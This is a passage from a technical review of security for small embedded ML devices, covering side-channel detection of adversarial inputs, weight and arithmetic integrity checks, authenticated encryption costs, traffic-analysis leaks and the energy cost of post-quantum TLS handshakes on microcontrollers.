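where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of n values, and μ₀ is the value to compare with the mean. This tests whether an average differs from μ₀. AdvScan needs to know whether one new value is unusual, which requires dividing by roughly s instead of s/√n.

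With 100 baseline values, the difference is a factor of ten. In the example above, a harmless 6 with a correlation of 0.89 is only half a standard deviation below average, but the formula gives t = 5 and triggers an alarm. More than 60% of harmless inputs would deviate by at least half a standard deviation. Since AdvScan raised no false alarms, the actual program presumably used a different calculation.

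The band-pass filter's frequency, 26.25 MHz, is also too high for the microcontrollers' own converters. A converter can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, and these take 5.14 and 5.33 million samples a second, so their limit is about 2.6 MHz. A 26.25 MHz signal might still appear in the samples as a lower frequency, about 0.55 or 0.40 MHz depending on the converter. The designer would then have to move the filter to that frequency, and noise from other frequencies would mix with the signal.

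Paul and Zuzak do not explain how the on-chip version deals with this. The detection results probably come from the external converter, which takes 105 million samples a second, while the 2.6 ms latency is for the on-chip version. They report no separate accuracy figures for the on-chip version, which a small battery-powered product would most likely use.

It is also unclear what the filtered signal represents. The external converter's trace lasts 48 µs, and a filter 20 kHz wide reduces such a short trace to nearly a sine wave. The correlation between two such waves depends mostly on how well they line up in time, so AdvScan may be responding to tiny timing differences as much as to the activations.

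### Informed attackers and changing conditions

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. This attacker starts with a strong perturbation and weakens it until AdvScan stops raising the alarm. In all 500 runs of each attack, the perturbation was too weak to fool the model by the time the alarm stopped.

This is a weak test because the attacker never optimises against the detector. A stronger attacker would search for an input that gets the wrong label and also produces last-layer activations like those of a real member of that class. The Carlini-Wagner attack already minimises a formula with several terms, so adding one for the activations would be easy. Paul and Zuzak's threat model allows for such an attacker, since it includes a malicious model owner who knows all the weights. The search might fail, but their experiment does not rule out success.

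Harmless traces also change with temperature, supply voltage and the age of the chip. If heat moved the average correlation three standard deviations towards a threshold set about 4.7 standard deviations away, some 5% of harmless inputs would cross it. At ten inferences a second, that would cause a false alarm about every two seconds. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge drift and recommend periodic recalibration, but they report no tests at different temperatures.

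Recalibrating each device requires about 100 trusted inputs per class. For the photograph classifier, these would take up about 3 MB, three times the flash memory of the boards that Zhang and colleagues tested. Protection against theft may also interfere with the detector, because randomising the weights, as Kurian and colleagues do, would probably blur the differences that AdvScan detects.

AdvScan is therefore promising as a source of warnings, but the evidence is too weak to justify letting it block answers or shut down a device by itself.

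### Recognising altered weights from power traces

Altered weights are easier to detect than adversarial examples because the owner can always test the model with the same input. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) recorded 500 traces of an unaltered model processing one fixed input. They later ran that input several more times and used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, to see whether the new traces differed from the old ones.

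The Michscan tests used four models on the same type of Cortex-M4 chip as in AdvScan. Some altered models contained a hidden trigger, some had a retrained last layer, and others had four weights changed by a bit-flip attack. With five traces per check, Michscan recognised all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of unaltered ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of checks could still give a false alarm. At that rate, hourly checks would give about one false alarm every five or six days.

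The results with only three traces are harder to explain. Michscan flagged 26 to 77 of every 100 unaltered cases, depending on the model. A valid test with a threshold of 0.00001 should flag about one in 100,000, however few traces it uses. Either the new traces differed from the baseline without any attack, or the researchers did not apply the test as described. The filter frequency of 26.25 MHz is also puzzling, because Michscan found the chip's only clear peak at 225 kHz, which an on-chip converter could easily record.

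### Hashes and checksums for weights

If the owner can read the weights, the device can check them directly instead of inferring changes from power consumption. It can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the weights changes, and compare it with a reference hash stored where the attacker cannot reach it. If hashing takes 30 clock cycles per byte, the 627 KB file of Yadav's classifier needs about 19 million cycles, or 78 ms at 240 MHz, which is about half as long as an inference. Most devices would therefore hash the weights at start-up and only occasionally afterwards, so they could miss a change between checks.

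Dedicated circuits can reduce the overhead of such checks. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* describes a chip with lightweight cryptographic checks that detect errors in the model and double as a fault sensor.

A checksum is faster than a hash but easier to evade. Suppose a device stores the sum of each group of 8-bit weights. An attacker flips the top bit of two weights in one group, changing 20 to −108 and −90 to 38. The sum of the two weights is −70 before and after, so the group's total is unchanged and the check passes.

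*RADAR* (2021) addresses this with a secret key that determines which weights to add and which to subtract. If the key makes the second weight negative, the sum changes from 110 to −146 and reveals the attack. If the key gives both weights the same sign, the two changes still cancel. RADAR also builds each group from weights stored some distance apart, so an attacker who targets neighbouring weights is less likely to change two in the same group.

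Checksums usually need extra storage. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid this by hiding the check data inside the model. They first flip random bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where errors do the most damage. For these layers, they compute an error-correcting code over the most significant bits of each weight and store it in the least significant bits of less sensitive layers. They use a secret key to hide the code and to scatter neighbouring weights across different groups, so a concentrated attack does not overwhelm any one group.

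An attack with 500 carefully chosen bit flips cut an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten classes. SANAI restored accuracy to 94.9%. A circuit that checks weights as they load into an accelerator adds 0.41% to the area and 0.63% to the dynamic power, needs no extra memory and causes no delays. Those figures cover only the detection of single-bit flips, not the full error correction. The main fault model also assumes that errors do not affect the layers that hold the hidden code, but an attacker could target those layers.

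A device's need for these defences depends on its memory. Many bit-flip attacks use RowHammer, in which software accesses rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This threatens Linux boards with DRAM more than microcontrollers, which usually keep their weights in flash and on-chip SRAM. An attacker who can rewrite the flash can change the weights on either kind of device.

### Checking the arithmetic

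A glitch during the calculation can produce a wrong answer even when the weights are correct. Running the model twice would catch most such errors but double the time. A checksum catches nearly as many of the errors in the multiplications and adds much less time.

If a layer has two inputs, 4 and 5, and two neurons with weights (2, 1) and (−1, 3), its outputs are 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and −1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 11, which add up to 24. The column sums of the weights are (1, 4), and 1 × 4 + 4 × 5 is also 24. If a fault turns the 11 into 43, the outputs add up to 56 and the two totals no longer match. The designer can compute the column sums in advance. A layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs needs 16,384 multiplications, and the check adds at most 320 more.

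Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to microcontrollers in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*. The checksum works only for linear operations, so their software computes the remaining steps of each layer, such as rounding and activation functions, twice. They simulated 200,000 runs of each version of each model, with one random bit flip in a processor register per run. The table shows how often a wrong output went undetected.

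| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Added run time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 35.5% | 0.19% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Spoken keywords | 17.5% | 0.03% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Person detection | 13.7% | 0.18% | 24.6% | 1.5% |
| Image classification | 27.8% | 0.07% | 14.4% | 4.4% |

Many of these errors change the scores slightly without changing the predicted class. A reduced version that mainly prevents wrong classifications adds only 5.9 to 12.6% to the run time of the last three models.

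Flagging activations outside their normal range adds even less overhead, but it doesn't work well on small devices. Sharif and colleagues point out that the activations of 8-bit models already use the whole range from −128 to 127, so few errors fall outside it.

The simulated faults were random, whereas an attacker chooses where to inject a fault. An attacker who can make the processor skip a chosen instruction might also make it skip the one that compares the two sums. Checksums therefore make a deliberate fault attack harder, but the figures in the table do not predict how often such an attack would succeed.

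Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, designed checks against a known laser attack on activation functions. One target is the sigmoid function, y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula gives

y / (1 − y) = eˣ

For x = 1, the correct output is 0.731 and both sides equal 2.718. If the laser makes the processor skip the minus sign, the output is 0.269. The left side is then 0.368, so the check fails.

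In simulations, MAED detected 92 to 99.9% of faults in sigmoid and tanh, a similar function. Detection rates were lowest for a single fault, which may be all an attacker needs. On an FPGA, the check used 1.3% more lookup tables and raised the energy per sigmoid by 30%, from 10.59 to 13.75 nJ.

Ahmadi and colleagues report an overhead below 1% for their check on a microcontroller, but their unprotected sigmoid already takes 9.9 million clock cycles, or 620 ms. An 8-bit model can look up the sigmoid's value in a 256-entry table within a few cycles, so the 13,120 cycles that the check adds would take far longer than the lookup itself. For ReLU, a simpler function that many small networks use, the check doubles the computing time. It detects outputs that an attacker has forced to zero but would miss a wrong positive number.

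MAED does not protect the weights, and none of the checks on weights or arithmetic can detect an adversarial example, because the model processes it correctly. These checks do have a practical advantage over AdvScan, in that a failed check usually has a specific remedy. The device can repeat the calculation after a passing fault, or reload the weights from a trusted copy if the error persists.

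## How encrypted messages work on a small device and what each one costs

Even if a device computes the right answer, someone on the network can read or change it on its way to the server. Secure channels prevent this by protecting each message with authenticated encryption.

### One message, step by step

Suppose that a camera sends a 20-byte result containing the detected class, a confidence score and the time. The camera and the server already share a secret 128-bit key, which they agreed on when they opened the connection. For each message, the camera takes four steps:

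1. It raises a counter by one, say to 1,042, and derives a nonce from it. A nonce is a number that the camera must never use twice with the same key.
2. It feeds the key and the nonce into a cipher, which produces a stream of random-looking bytes. Combining this keystream with the message by exclusive or gives the ciphertext, which is as long as the message.
3. It computes a tag, a short code that depends on the key, the nonce, the ciphertext and any header that has to stay readable.
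4. It sends the ciphertext, the tag and usually part of the counter.

The server computes the tag itself and discards the message if the two tags differ or if it has already accepted a message with the same counter value. Otherwise it decrypts the result.

An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message except its length. A forger has to guess the tag, and an 8-byte tag has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A burglar who recorded yesterday's "nobody there" message can't replay it today, because the server rejects a counter value it has already accepted.

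All this depends on never repeating a nonce. Two messages with the same key and nonce also have the same keystream, which cancels out when an eavesdropper combines the ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

If a device encrypts two results with the same key and counter value, an eavesdropper who knows the first result can work out the second. The most likely cause of a repeated value is a power failure that resets the counter to zero. Saving the counter to flash after every message would wear out the memory, so a device can reserve numbers in blocks. For example, it stores the value 2,000 before using number 1,001, and after a power failure it resumes at 2,001.

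Short messages in cars leave little room for an authentication tag. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) describes SecOC, an industry standard for authenticating messages between a car's control units. On the classic CAN bus, the tag and part of the counter must share eight bytes with the data, so two of the standard's profiles shorten the tag to 24 or 28 bits. With a 24-bit tag, an attacker making 2,000 guesses a second would get a forged message accepted about every 2.3 hours. With a 64-bit tag, which the SecOC specification describes as sufficient, it would take about 290 million years. The specification leaves manufacturers to ensure that the counter survives a restart.

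### Where protection starts and ends

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web pages, runs over TCP, which delivers data in order, so both ends can count messages themselves instead of sending a counter. DTLS 1.3 does the same job over UDP, where packets can get lost, so it sends the last 8 or 16 bits of the counter with each message. OSCORE protects individual messages of CoAP, a compact counterpart of HTTP for small devices. Bluetooth and LoRaWAN, a network protocol for LoRa radios, include encryption in their own protocols.

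| Protocol | Who can read the message | Bytes added per message |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Device and whoever ends the TCP connection | 14 |
| DTLS 1.3 | Device and whoever ends the UDP session | 11 |
| OSCORE | Device and the final application | 13 for a request, 11 for a response |
| Bluetooth Low Energy | The two radios | 4 |
| LoRaWAN | Device and application server | 4, plus a 2-byte counter in the header |

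The first three byte counts come from *Comparison of CoAP Security Protocols* (Preuß Mattsson, Palombini and Vučinić, 2025) and assume an 8-byte tag. A 16-byte tag, which is more common on the web, adds another 8 bytes. DTLS 1.3 adds 11 bytes: the 8-byte tag, one byte of the counter, one byte for the message type, and one byte that identifies the format and the current keys. The previous version, DTLS 1.2, added 29 bytes because it sent the full counter twice, the second time as part of the nonce.

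The transport protocol adds its own header, typically 20 bytes for TCP and 8 for UDP. This brings the total overhead to 34 bytes for a TLS message over TCP and 19 for a DTLS message over UDP, not counting the internet protocol header. TCP also sends extra messages.

If an intermediary handles the message, how far the device has to trust it matters more than how many bytes the encryption adds. Small devices often communicate through a CoAP proxy, which can answer requests for a sensor while the sensor sleeps. TLS and DTLS encryption ends at the proxy, so the proxy can read and change everything. OSCORE lets the proxy read only what it needs to forward the message. Like TLS, Bluetooth encryption protects a heart monitor's data only as far as the phone it connects to. LoRaWAN encrypts the data all the way to the application server, but the network operator's server checks the tag used to detect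 changes, so the application server has to trust the operator not to alter the data.

Radio-level encryption may also be off. According to *Things that Matter* (2026), manufacturers often disable it by default, and users turn it off to save energy or improve performance. A designer who needs a secure channel should therefore add one of the first three protocols, even if the radio has its own encryption.

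### AES in software and in hardware

AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles one 16-byte block at a time. CCM and GCM are two standard ways of building authenticated encryption from it. Zhang and Sadredini (2025), in *CryptoSRAM*, give the speed of both on the STM32L562, a microcontroller with a Cortex-M33 core, with and without the chip's built-in AES unit. In software, AES-CCM encrypts 0.86 MB a second. The chip runs at 110 MHz and draws 11.21 mA at 1.8 V, or 20.2 mW, which gives

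110,000,000 / 860,000 = 128 cycles per byte

20.2 mW / 860,000 bytes per second = 23 nJ per byte

| Method on the STM32L562 | Cycles per byte | Energy per byte |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128-CCM, software | 128 | 23 nJ |
| AES-128-GCM, software | 126 | 23 nJ |
| AES-128-CCM, AES unit | 11 | 2.1 nJ |
| AES-128-GCM, AES unit | 7 | 1.3 nJ |

The AES unit reduces energy by a factor of 11 for CCM and 18 for GCM. The real saving is probably a little smaller, because Zhang and Sadredini left out the unit's own extra power draw. Other chips show similar gains. On the ESP32-S3, the AES unit cut one test from 77,233 to 8,005 cycles, according to *Efficient Implementation of CRYSTALS-KYBER Key Encapsulation Mechanism on ESP32* (2025).

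Without such a unit, a very small processor can use more energy than a larger one. In *SAILOR* (2026), which compares tiny RISC-V cores, an AES-128 encryption takes 705 µs and 563 nJ on PicoRV32, but 4,064 µs and 2,490 nJ on SERV, which saves area by processing one bit at a time.

### Ascon, the lightweight standard

Many cheap chips have no AES unit. In August 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, published Ascon, a family of algorithms for devices with limited resources (NIST, 2025). Its authenticated cipher, Ascon-AEAD128, encrypts and computes the authentication tag in one process instead of running AES separately for each.

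Ascon-AEAD128 keeps 320 bits of internal state, as *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* explains. It first mixes the key and the nonce into the state with 12 rounds of scrambling. It then combines each 16-byte block of the message with part of the state to get the ciphertext, and runs 8 rounds between blocks. Another 12 rounds produce the authentication tag.

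Short messages therefore need more rounds per byte. With no header to authenticate, a 20-byte result needs 12 + 8 + 12 = 32 rounds, or 1.6 per byte, while a 10,000-byte image needs 12 + 625 × 8 + 12 = 5,024 rounds, or about 0.5 per byte.

da Silva e Silva, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMA*, compared software versions of AES and Ascon on three STM32 microcontrollers. The table gives the energy for one encryption and the size of the complete program.

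| Processor core | AES-128 energy | Ascon-128 energy | Program with AES | Program with Ascon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M0+ | 2.57 µJ | 3.54 µJ | 23.3 KB | 23.9 KB |
| Cortex-M33 | 2.39 µJ | 2.22 µJ | 34.8 KB | 38.2 KB |
| Cortex-M7 | 3.63 µJ | 3.46 µJ | 36.6 KB | 36.9 KB |

The two ciphers look about equal, but the comparison is probably unfair to Ascon. da Silva e Silva and colleagues warn that encryption alone and authenticated encryption serve different purposes, and the AES figures appear to cover a single block without an authentication tag. AES-CCM runs AES at least four times for a one-block message, so adding authentication would make AES take several times as much computation.

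The program sizes include start-up code and drivers, so only the differences between them are informative. Using Ascon instead of AES adds 0.3 to 3.4 KB to the program, and both versions need about 2.2 to 2.5 KB of RAM. Neither would be hard to fit beside Yadav's scene classifier.

The quality of the code matters more than the choice of cipher. On the Cortex-M33, the AES result works out at 150 nJ per byte, while Zhang and Sadredini's figures work out at 14 nJ per byte for AES without authentication on the same type of core. In the slower code, decryption takes almost five times as long as encryption. This would not slow down CCM or GCM, because both use only AES encryption, even to decrypt a message.

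Ascon is also small as a circuit. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) compares versions of Ascon-128a, the close predecessor of the NIST cipher, that perform different numbers of rounds per clock cycle. Encrypting four bytes takes 24 rounds, so a circuit that performs r rounds per cycle needs 24/r + 3 cycles. With one round per cycle, it takes 27 cycles and uses 1,061 lookup tables. With two, it takes 15 cycles (150 ns at 100 MHz) and uses 1,677 tables. A version that does the whole encryption in one step uses 15,603 tables and still takes 90 ns. The two-round circuit is more than half the size of the heartbeat network on the Lattice FPGA, so even a lightweight cipher takes noticeable space on the smallest chips.

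### A 20-byte result and a 10 kB image

For most small devices, encryption is a minor part of the energy needed to send a message. On the STM32L562, AES-CCM needs about 1,024 cycles each time it runs AES. It runs AES twice for each block and about three more times per message, so a 20-byte result, which takes up two blocks, needs some 7,200 cycles, or 1.3 µJ. For a 10,000-byte image, the extra runs hardly matter, and encryption takes 23.5 nJ per byte, or 235 µJ in total.

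Radio energy varies more. *Comparative Performance Analysis of Lightweight Cryptographic Algorithms on Resource-Constrained IoT Platforms* (Sorescu, Chiriac and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which an nRF5340, another Cortex-M33 chip, sent 300 KB over Bluetooth. With an efficient cipher such as Ascon, encryption and transmission together used just under 0.75 µJ per byte. *ZT-RIASE* uses an older figure of 0.66 µJ per bit, or 5.3 µJ per byte. The table takes these figures as the low and high ends of the range, and assumes that DTLS 1.3 sends the image in ten packets.

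| | 20-byte result | 10 kB image |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in software | 1.3 µJ | 235 µJ |
| Encryption in the AES unit | about 0.1 µJ | 21 µJ |
| Added bytes | 11 (55%) | 110 (1.1%) |
| Sending the added bytes | 8–58 µJ | 83–580 µJ |
| Sending the data itself | 15–106 µJ | 7.5–53 mJ |

The radio uses most of the energy in both cases. For the result, sending the 11 added bytes takes 6 to 45 times as much energy as software encryption, so a more compact protocol saves more energy than a faster cipher. For the image, sending the added bytes takes about as much energy as software encryption, and both take little compared with sending the image itself. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues agree that processing energy is almost negligible compared with radio energy on slow, low-power networks.

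*ZT-RIASE* attributes 61% of a login session's energy to the radio, but its own formula and figures put the share at about 98%. Transmitting 768 bits at 0.66 µJ per bit takes 507 µJ, while five AES operations at 2.17 µJ each take 11 µJ.

The table leaves out the energy a radio uses to wake up, listen and forward other devices' messages, which can be far larger than the amounts listed. Sorescu and colleagues also tested a Bluetooth mesh in which boards relayed each other's 4-byte temperature readings. Each board drew 46 to 50 mW with a report every ten seconds, whichever cipher it used, and 80 to 89 mW with a report every second. If both ranges describe networks of the same size, each extra round of reports used roughly 40 mJ per board, about as much as one inference by Yadav's classifier.

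The ciphers are unlikely to explain the spread between 80 and 89 mW, although the paper attributes it to them and recommends against the least efficient one, XChaCha20. A processor drawing 20 mW would have to compute for nearly half of every second to add 9 mW to the average power. Encrypting four bytes takes microseconds, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as radio activity.

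Encryption speed matters more for a device that streams raw video. Zhang and Sadredini calculate that a basic camera at 30 frames a second produces 18.4 MB a second, slightly more than the STM32L562's AES unit can encrypt with GCM. They propose encrypting data inside the memory, which reached 44 MB a second with GCM in simulations. A battery-powered sensor would gain little, because its radio sends data far more slowly.

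### How local inference changes the radio bill

Running the model on the device lets it send the result instead of the image, which cuts the number of bytes sent by a factor of several hundred. Whether this saves energy depends on the radio. Yadav's classifier uses 38.6 mJ per inference, and its 96-by-96-pixel input would take about 9 kB at one byte per pixel. Encrypting and sending a 10 kB image takes about 54 mJ with the less efficient radio, so local inference saves nearly 30%. With the efficient Bluetooth connection, sending the image takes about 8 mJ, so local inference uses about five times as much energy as sending the image.

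The break-even point is 38.6 mJ / 10,000 bytes, or about 3.9 µJ per byte. A more efficient chip, a smaller model or a larger image would lower it. Sending an image is hardly practical on very slow networks. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues describe networks that carry frames of tens of bytes a few times a day, and a 10,000-byte image would need about 200 frames of 50 bytes.

Local inference also lets the device transmit only when something has changed. A camera that checks a room every minute might then send ten results a day instead of 1,440 images. This saves energy with any radio, but an eavesdropper who detects a message learns that something happened in the room.

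### What size and timing give away

Encryption hides what a message says, but not its length, timing or direction. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) treats this as a by-product of efficient communication rather than a flaw in the ciphers. If a camera sends its result as text, an observer may be able to tell "cat" from "intruder" by the length of the message. If it sends a message only when it sees a person, an observer who knows this can infer from any message that the camera has seen someone.

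*Things that Matter* measured this leak in Matter, a smart-home standard that encrypts its messages. A passive eavesdropper could identify the type of device, such as a lamp, lock or plug, with at least 88% accuracy. The traffic patterns were the same across manufacturers. *WiFinger* (2025) uses encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to recognise individual events, such as a lamp switching on or a question to a voice assistant.

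Padding each packet with between 1 and 100 random bytes completely stopped *WiFinger* from identifying events, with the lowest bandwidth overhead of the defences tested. On a small sensor, however, the average padding of 50 bytes would increase the 31-byte encrypted result by more than 160% and use another 38 to 270 µJ. Random padding may also fail against an attacker who records the same event many times, because the average length still depends on the event.

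Padding every packet to the same maximum size hides the length completely, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) notes, but uses a lot of bandwidth. In tests reported in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), it added about 1,274 bytes. If that is the increase per packet, sending the extra bytes would take 1 to 7 mJ, roughly 40 times as much energy as sending the encrypted result. A device that sends only classification results needs no padding if it gives every result the same 20-byte format, with a number for each class.

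Timing is harder to hide. *I Send, Therefore I Leak* (2019) points out that a LoRa sensor could hide everything by transmitting constantly, but this would occupy the whole channel and drain the battery. It is more practical to send one message at every scheduled time, using a dummy when there is nothing to report. A real alarm can then be delayed by as long as the interval between messages.

If the device sends one message a minute, the bytes themselves would take at most 0.24 J a day, compared with 56 J for running one inference a minute. On the Bluetooth mesh, where each round takes 40 mJ, the same schedule would take about 58 J a day and double the device's energy use.

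Less regular schemes can use a lot of bandwidth and still fail. *I Still See You* (2024) reports that several existing defences add 97% to 199% to traffic, and warns that attackers may be able to recognise and filter out the fake messages.

### Valid messages from compromised devices

A valid tag shows that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody changed it in transit, but the message can still be false. If someone holds an adversarial example in front of the camera, the model produces a wrong result and the device encrypts it correctly. Similarly, if someone warms a temperature sensor with a lighter, the device sends a false reading with a valid tag.

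An attacker on the network can still block messages. The server can detect a missing message from a gap in the counter, but only when a later message arrives. The attacker can also hold back a message and deliver it an hour later, and the server will accept it if no newer message has arrived. The counter can't reveal this delay, which is one reason to include the time in the result.

Software that takes over the device can read results before the device encrypts them. It can also use the AES unit to encrypt false results, so it may not need to copy the key. The server is vulnerable in the same way, and a single intruder there may be able to read the messages of every device.

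Someone who steals the device may be able to extract the key. According to *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026), Espressif has published an advisory about the ESP32-S3, the chip that runs Yadav's classifier. An attacker can recover a 128-bit key from the chip's AES unit by disturbing the supply voltage during encryption and comparing the faulty outputs with correct ones. If every device has its own key, the thief can impersonate only the stolen device.

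## The cost of opening a secure connection, now and with post-quantum cryptography

Encrypting a 20-byte result takes about a microjoule once the device and the server share a key. Agreeing on that key takes several millijoules, or more than 50 if the software is poorly suited to the chip. The device and server agree on the key in a handshake, which also lets the device check that it has reached the right server.

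### The handshake, message by message

Small devices usually act as the client, waking up to contact a server and report. In TLS 1.3, the device can send its first data after one round trip. The table lists the messages in order, with the size of the keys, signatures and check values in each. The elliptic-curve column gives sizes for X25519 key exchange and ECDSA signatures, both widely used today. The post-quantum column gives sizes for ML-KEM-512 key exchange and ML-DSA-44 signatures, the smallest versions of the new standards.

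| Message | Sender | Work for the device | Bytes, elliptic curve | Bytes, post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Device | Generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half | 32 | 800 |
| ServerHello | Server | Computes the shared secret from the server's reply | 32 | 768 |
| EncryptedExtensions | Server | Decrypts some settings | – | – |
| Certificate | Server | Checks the signature on the server's public key | 128 | 3,732 |
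| CertificateVerify | Server | Checks the server's signature on the handshake so far | 64 | 2,420 |
| Finished | Server | Checks a code computed from all earlier messages | 32 | 32 |
| Finished | Device | Computes a similar code | 32 | 32 |

A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular server. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also has to sign the current handshake with the matching private key. The client and server use the Finished codes to check whether someone changed a message on the way.

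The device spends nearly all its computation on making the key pair, computing the shared secret and checking the two signatures. If the server also requires proof of the device's identity, the device has to send its own certificate and sign the handshake. The device chooses a key-exchange method without first checking which ones the server accepts. If the server rejects the choice, the device has to make a second key pair and wait for another round trip.

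The listed items add up to 320 bytes for the elliptic-curve pair and 7,784 bytes for the post-quantum pair. Certificates also contain other fields, and many servers send a chain of two or three certificates.

### Why the key exchange has to change

X25519 uses a fixed point G on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The device picks a secret number a and sends aG, which is G added to itself a times. The server picks b and sends bG. Both can now compute the same point:

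a(bG) = b(aG) = abG

An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but can't feasibly work out a or b with an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, which also breaks RSA. Nobody has built such a machine, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive, which may be decades for a heart recording but hardly any time for a message that a room was empty.

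Post-quantum signatures are less urgent because an attacker can't forge a signature in a handshake that has already taken place. But a sensor sold in 2027 may still be in use in 2037, and if it accepts only RSA signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could then impersonate its server.

ML-KEM protects its secrets by adding small errors to a calculation. A toy version works with single numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 3,329:

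1. The device picks a small secret, 3, and a small error, 2. It publishes 1,000 and 1,000 × 3 + 2 = 3,002.
2. The server wants to send the bit 1, which it represents as 1,665, about half of 3,329. It picks its own small number, 2, and two errors of −1. It sends 1,000 × 2 − 1 = 1,999 and 3,002 × 2 − 1 + 1,665 = 7,668, which leaves a remainder of 1,010.
3. The device computes 1,010 − 3 × 1,999 = −4,987, which is equivalent to 1,671. This is close to 1,665, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 would have meant 0.

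Anyone could break the toy example by trying every secret. ML-KEM-512 uses 512 secret numbers, and the errors keep an attacker from solving for them with ordinary algebra. Its keys take hundreds of bytes because they hold so many values. The calculations are easy, though, since each number fits in 12 bits and a cheap processor can multiply two of them in one instruction. X25519 multiplies 255-bit numbers, and a 32-bit chip has to build each product from dozens of smaller ones.

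### Deadlines, and doubts about the replacement

A US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Infosecurity Magazine). New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain expects its high-priority services to finish the move by 2031 (Gillot, Buchanan and Turino, 2026, *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*), and the EU's target for high-risk uses is the end of 2030 (Puch, Ta and Beckel, 2026, *Benchmarking Post-Quantum Cryptography in Lightweight Virtualization Environments on Embedded Hardware*). These deadlines don't directly bind makers of home sensors, but a company that sells to hospitals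 or power grids will probably find them in its customers' contracts.

At the start of December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call. The details of the discoveries are still secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

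Anthropic recently published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It currently poses no practical danger. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 this way. The attack has an advantage only on much larger versions of the underlying problem than the standards use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises those already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose data than the attack is.

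CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their algorithms are easy to replace. All three precautions are harder to take on a microcontroller than on a server.

### Thirty-six combinations on four devices

The best measurements on microcontrollers come from Gillot and colleagues, who tested six key-exchange methods with six signature methods. One key exchange was a hybrid that runs X25519 and ML-KEM-768 together, so an attacker must break both. The devices were a Raspberry Pi Pico W (Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz, 264 KB of RAM), a Pico 2 W (Cortex-M33, 150 MHz, 520 KB), an ESP32 (240 MHz) and a Raspberry Pi Zero (a 1 GHz Linux board). All ran wolfSSL, an encryption library for embedded devices, and connected to a laptop over home Wi-Fi.

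The researchers timed 1,000 handshakes for each combination. To measure energy, they repeated each handshake for 180 seconds with a USB power meter in the supply line, subtracted the energy that the idle board would have used, and calculated handshakes per joule. The table shows their results converted to millijoules per handshake.

| Key exchange and server signature | Pico W | Pico 2 W | ESP32 | Pi Zero |
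|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256, RSA | 738 ms, 10.9 mJ | 79 ms, 3.2 mJ | 122 ms, 16.4 mJ | 22 ms, 4.0 mJ |
| X25519, RSA | 334 ms, 9.8 mJ | 65 ms, 2.8 mJ | 874 ms, 54.3 mJ | 18 ms, 4.1 mJ |
| ML-KEM-512, RSA | 194 ms, 7.6 mJ | 62 ms, 2.7 mJ | 98 ms, 14.0 mJ | 17 ms, 3.3 mJ |
| ML-KEM-512, ML-DSA-44 | 197 ms, 7.0 mJ | 93 ms, 4.9 mJ | 115 ms, 17.7 mJ | 20 ms, 3.8 mJ |
| ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 | Out of memory | 119 ms, 4.4 mJ | 147 ms, 20.7 mJ | 26 ms, 4.5 mJ |
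| ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 | Out of memory | 163 ms, 7.0 mJ | 193 ms, 22.9 mJ | 33 ms, 5.6 mJ |
| Hybrid, RSA | 473 ms, 11.4 mJ | 91 ms, 3.6 mJ | 997 ms, 48.3 mJ | 23 ms, 4.4 mJ |
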